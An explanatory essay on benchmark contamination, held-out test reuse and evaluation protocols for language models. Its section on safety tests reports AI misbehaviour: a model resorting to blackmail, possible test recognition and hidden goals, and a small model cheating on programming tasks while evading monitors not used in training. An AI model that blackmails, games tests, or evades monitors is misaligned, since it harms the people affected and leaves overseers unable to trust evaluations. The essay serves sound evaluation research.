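For long documents, the Olmo 3 team used the RULER benchmark during development and held out HELMET, which overlaps somewhat with RULER. The model shows no sign of fitting RULER unusually well, even though its training data included synthetic word-counting tasks and RULER also has counting tasks. On the longest inputs, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 was 9.1 points behind Mistral Small 3.1 on RULER and only 0.2 behind on HELMET.

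Comparisons with other developers' models are harder to interpret, because one team may hold out a benchmark that another used as a target. OLMo 2 7B led Llama 3.1 8B by an average of 1.2 points on OLMo 2's development benchmarks but trailed it by 2.3 on the three held-out benchmarks. OLMo 2's data may fit its own development benchmarks, or Meta may have used some of the three as targets for Llama. Gaperon 8B scored 37.8 points below Olmo 3 7B on the development mathematics tasks but 10.4 points above it on DeepMind Mathematics. Gaperon's training data may have contained exercises similar to those in DeepMind Mathematics.

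The Allen Institute for AI used the same approach for post-training. *Tulu 3* (2024) pairs each development benchmark with one from an unseen suite whose tasks were designed separately. Between the first stage of post-training and the final 70-billion-parameter model, the average rose by 2.6 points on the development benchmarks and 3.4 on the unseen ones. But the gain in mathematics barely transferred. The score rose by 9.3 points on MATH, the development benchmark, and by 0.1 on DeepMind Mathematics, the unseen one. The averages did not show this because the score on an unseen programming test rose by 9.4 points.

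Choosing the pairs takes judgement. MMLU-Pro shares much of MMLU's content, so it would not reveal a bias towards MMLU's subjects. A loosely related benchmark can show a drop because it tests something else. *Olmo 3* describes a partly empirical method that groups benchmarks if they rank existing models in a similar order. The team applied it to 23,000 scores from 70 models, then moved some tasks by hand so that each group had a single format. An evaluator looking for control benchmarks would instead want related tests in different formats, since two tests with the same format can share a gain that comes only from the format.

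### How a suite loses its seal

A developer can unintentionally turn a held-out benchmark into a development benchmark by checking the score, changing the data if the score is disappointing, and checking again. After twenty rounds, they have kept whatever data choices raised the score, just as if they had targeted the benchmark deliberately.

*Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on a family of open models, says the team monitored a held-out set of benchmarks during development to check whether its post-training recipe was overfitting to the development suite. This way, the team can detect overfitting earlier than with a suite it runs only at the end. But if it changes the recipe in response, the held-out scores have started to influence the model.

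*Agaram 2.5B* (2026), on a small model for Tamil, describes a stricter practice. For each test set, the team recorded who wrote it, what they used it for and how much it had influenced development. The team ran no model on the sealed set of 100 prompts until they had chosen a finalist. They then used the set for one main comparison and logged two later uses as information only. The same person wrote the sealed set and the development set to one specification, so a gain specific to that kind of prompt could carry over. With only 100 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of five percentage points, so the finalist would need to win about 60 comparisons before anyone could rule out chance. The team did not seal their ten-message test of how the model responds to people in distress, and they used it to guide targeted rounds of training.

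Statisticians have studied how to reuse a held-out set safely. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed an algorithm called Thresholdout in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). It stands between the developer and the held-out questions:

1. The developer asks for a score, and the algorithm computes it on both the open questions and the held-out ones.
2. If the two scores nearly agree, it returns the open score, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out questions.
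3. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out score with some random noise and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

Within the budget, the answers stay close to what fresh questions from the same source would give, even if each request depends on earlier answers. Agreements don't count against the budget, so the developer can make a very large number of requests. The budget limits how often the algorithm can catch overfitting, and according to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), this limit grows only with the square of the held-out set's size.

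Thresholdout's guarantee is too weak to confirm the differences of a point or two that often separate data recipes. *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019) proves an error bound that is never tighter than T/√β, where T is the threshold and β is the accepted chance of failure. With a threshold of two points and a 5% chance of failure, the bound is at best about nine points. Actual errors should usually be much smaller.

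*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a similar safeguard for public competitions. The algorithm shows a participant a new score only if it beats their previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. This makes it hard to learn about the test set through many tiny changes. Earlier work had shown that no practical algorithm can estimate every submission accurately when participants adapt to the answers. The Ladder avoids this problem because it guarantees accuracy only for the best submission so far. It remained useful on real submissions to a Kaggle competition, and it withstood practical attacks.

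A participant with many accounts can weaken this protection. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that, in the worst case, keeping the error within ε takes roughly M/ε³ test questions for M accounts, ignoring constants and logarithms. With one account and an error of two percentage points, that is about 125,000 questions, about 100 times the size of ARC-Challenge's test set.

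A more basic limit is that both methods protect only against luck. They control the noise E in the earlier model, so that a score would hold up on new questions from the same source, but they do not reduce the specific gain T. If a developer uses AGIEval to choose among data recipes, the chosen recipe will tend to suit AGIEval even if every score is exact. A corpus targeted at the benchmark with BETR would therefore pass Thresholdout. The only real protection against T is to check the benchmark rarely and base few decisions on the results.

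Researchers can also let others check that a set of held-out test questions hasn't changed. In *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (2026), a study of language models that reuse the same layers several times, the researchers fixed 8,517 test questions in advance and published a cryptographic hash of the list, a short fingerprint that would change if the list were altered. They reported results on PIQA and Social IQa, which had no role in development, separately from results on new questions taken from familiar benchmarks. They made no claims about ARC or MMLU, because they had no unused questions left from either.

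### Changing what the model has to do

An evaluator can also change the kind of task. The easiest way is to keep the questions and change the answer format. This showed that newer models' lead on ARC-Challenge existed only when they had to pick a letter. Changing the format can also expose a weakness in the test. *Olmo 3* reports that on CoQA, a reading comprehension benchmark, Olmo 3 32B scored 74.1 and Gemma 3 27B scored 12.4 when they had to write the answer. On a multiple-choice version of the same task, they scored 96.4 and 95.8, so Gemma's low score on the written version does not mean that it can barely read.

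But changing the format can create a difference between models' scores as well as remove one. *Tulu 3* reports that a prompt closer to ordinary use raised Qwen 2.5 7B's score on DeepMind Mathematics from 21.2 to 54.7 and lowered an older model's from 9.6 to 6.0, so a single alternative format isn't a neutral reference. Bean and colleagues recommend testing separately whether a model can follow the format and letting it retry, so that a failure to follow instructions isn't mistaken for a lack of the ability being tested. These methods don't help if the data favours the benchmark's subjects, because the subjects stay the same in every format.

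**Adversarially filtered questions** are those left after a benchmark's makers use existing models to remove questions with easy shortcuts. For example, HellaSwag's makers generated wrong endings by machine and kept those that a classifier had trouble telling from real ones. The method removes questions that a model can answer from style alone. However, it discards many questions, and it depends on the models used for filtering, so a later model may find other shortcuts. It can also discard questions that a model got right because it knew the subject, as probably happened with the robust subset of WMDP-Bio.

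Filtering a benchmark's questions offers little protection against targeted data, as BETR's results on HellaSwag showed. It removes shortcuts within the questions, whereas BETR changes the model's pretraining data.

Open-ended tasks, such as fixing a program or writing advice, have no answer options. They can show that a model recognises a good answer but wouldn't produce one, as in OpenAI's tests of models trained on documents about well-behaved AIs. They are also closer to what people want from a model, but Bean and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of the benchmarks they reviewed used complete real-world tasks.

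*Tulu 3* built a test of instruction following, graded mostly by a language model, for the set of benchmarks it kept out of development. The grader agreed with the majority of human raters 69.4% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with one another (67%). Because people often disagree about which answer is better, small differences between models are hard to detect. A language model used as a grader may also favour answers written in its own style, and a weak model may fail a long task for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested.

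### Safety tests that steer training

Safety tests are harder to keep out of development, because a developer who finds a dangerous behaviour ought to fix it, and the test that revealed it then guides training.

A critic of Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 argued that the company had weakened its evaluations as evidence of alignment by using them during training. By the critic's account, Anthropic ran the same evaluations on many snapshots of the model and used the results to steer training until the model passed most of them. The critic argued that any model released this way will pass, whether or not it is aligned. It might have learned to behave well only in the tested situations, or it might recognise tests and hide its real goals. The critic thought this model was unlikely to be hiding its goals, but objected that little in the system card ruled that out.

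One researcher who worked on the assessment replied that this misdescribed the process. Most of the assessment used adaptive methods, such as automated searches for prompts that make the model misbehave, rather than a fixed set of questions. When the team found that the model sometimes resorted to blackmail, they deliberately didn't train on similar scenarios, because that would have been too narrow a fix. He added that nobody had intended the assessment to prove that the model was safe. But he conceded that adaptive methods only postpone the problem, because a developer could keep training until its best searches stop finding anything, and a clean result would then again be weaker evidence that the model was safe.

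A colleague added that the team had given less weight to evaluations that had influenced training than to those that hadn't. He acknowledged that the separation wasn't strict, since they hadn't reserved any evaluation for the end.

The reply answers the accusation of training to a fixed test fairly well, but readers still have to rely on the team's account of what each result had influenced. A system card could list this for each evaluation, much as the Agaram team did for its test sets. Claude Sonnet 4.5's misleadingly low blackmail rate later showed that the risk the critic described is real.

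Even a test that nobody trains on may become less informative. In experiments from 2026, researchers trained a small model on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating, and penalised it when a monitor flagged its work as suspicious. Some monitors were language models that read its output, and others were probes, simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity. Training against one monitor sometimes made others worse at distinguishing cheating from honest work, even when they were of a different type and had not been used in training. In other cases, a monitor not used in training could still distinguish the two, but it gave all the cheating lower suspicion scores than before, so a warning threshold set before training would have missed it.

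The effect didn't always appear, and strong monitors were hard to fool. The experiments used few runs of one small model on one kind of task. They also involved training directly against a monitor, which exerts more pressure than choosing data. Still, they are a reason not to assume that a held-out safety test works just because the developer never used it. The developer needs evidence that the test still detects misbehaviour in the trained model, for instance from checking it against cases of cheating that people have confirmed.

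### A protocol for an outside evaluator

An evaluator who didn't build the model can still find out a good deal about how far its scores carry over, if the developer answers a few questions first:

- Which benchmarks helped to choose the pretraining and midtraining data, including those used to pick a quality classifier and those whose training questions served as models for synthetic data?
- Did the developer select whole sources or individual documents, and from how many candidates?
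- Which other tests did the team look at during development, how often, and did anything change as a result?
- Which tests did nobody run until the model was final?
- If the developer filtered out hazardous text, what did it use to define the hazard?

The evaluator should also ask for small models trained with and without the selection. Developers often already have these because they train them to choose the data. These models provide a proper baseline for the targeting gap, though the gap may be different at full size.

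Before running anything, the evaluator writes down the tests, the scoring rules and the comparisons, and publishes a hash of the plan. The tests then go from cheap to expensive, with the sealed suite last because a developer can't unsee its results:

1. **Leakage.** Check whether the model recites test items, for example with the method in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*. A leak doesn't always raise the score, however. When Olmo 3's developers compared midtraining with and without the leaked items, DROP and several other scores were inflated, but GSM8K's was not, probably because the leaked copies had a different format from the test.
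2. **New questions** that match the targeted benchmark.
3. **Other formats** for the same questions. If the evaluator can fine-tune the model, equal practice for every model belongs here too.
4. **Untargeted benchmarks**, at least two for each ability, by different makers and in different formats. Calculate a targeting gap for each ability separately.
5. **Open-ended tasks**, with people checking a sample of the grades.
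6. **The sealed suite**, once, after the developer has frozen the model.

| Result | Most likely reading | What to do with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Drops on new questions | Memorised answers, or a lucky pick among candidates | Replace it with the score on the new questions |
| Holds on new questions, drops in other formats | Practice with the format | Compare models only after equal practice |
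| Holds in all formats, drops on untargeted benchmarks | Data that fits the benchmark's topics or style | Report it as a result on that benchmark, not as a measure of the ability |
| Holds on untargeted benchmarks, drops on open-ended tasks | Skill at answering questions, or a problem with the tasks or grading | Check the grading, then rely on the tasks closest to the intended use |
| Holds throughout | Mostly general gain | Use it as evidence of the ability |
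| Hazard score is low only on the test that shaped the filter | A filter that fits the test | Don't treat it as evidence of safety |
| Safety score improves on questions but not in tasks | A learned response to that kind of question | Rely on the behaviour in tasks |

These are only the most likely readings. A drop on new questions can mean that the questions are harder. The comparison model helps rule this out, because harder questions should lower its score too. If several causes are present, the score will show a smaller drop at more than one step.

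In hazard tests, a falsely low score is more dangerous than a falsely high one, so the evaluator should give most weight to the highest score from any sound test and not average it with lower ones.

Some developers will refuse to say which benchmarks they used to choose their pretraining data. The evaluator then has to assume that they used every well-known public benchmark, and rely on tests that other people wrote after the developer had finished choosing its data.
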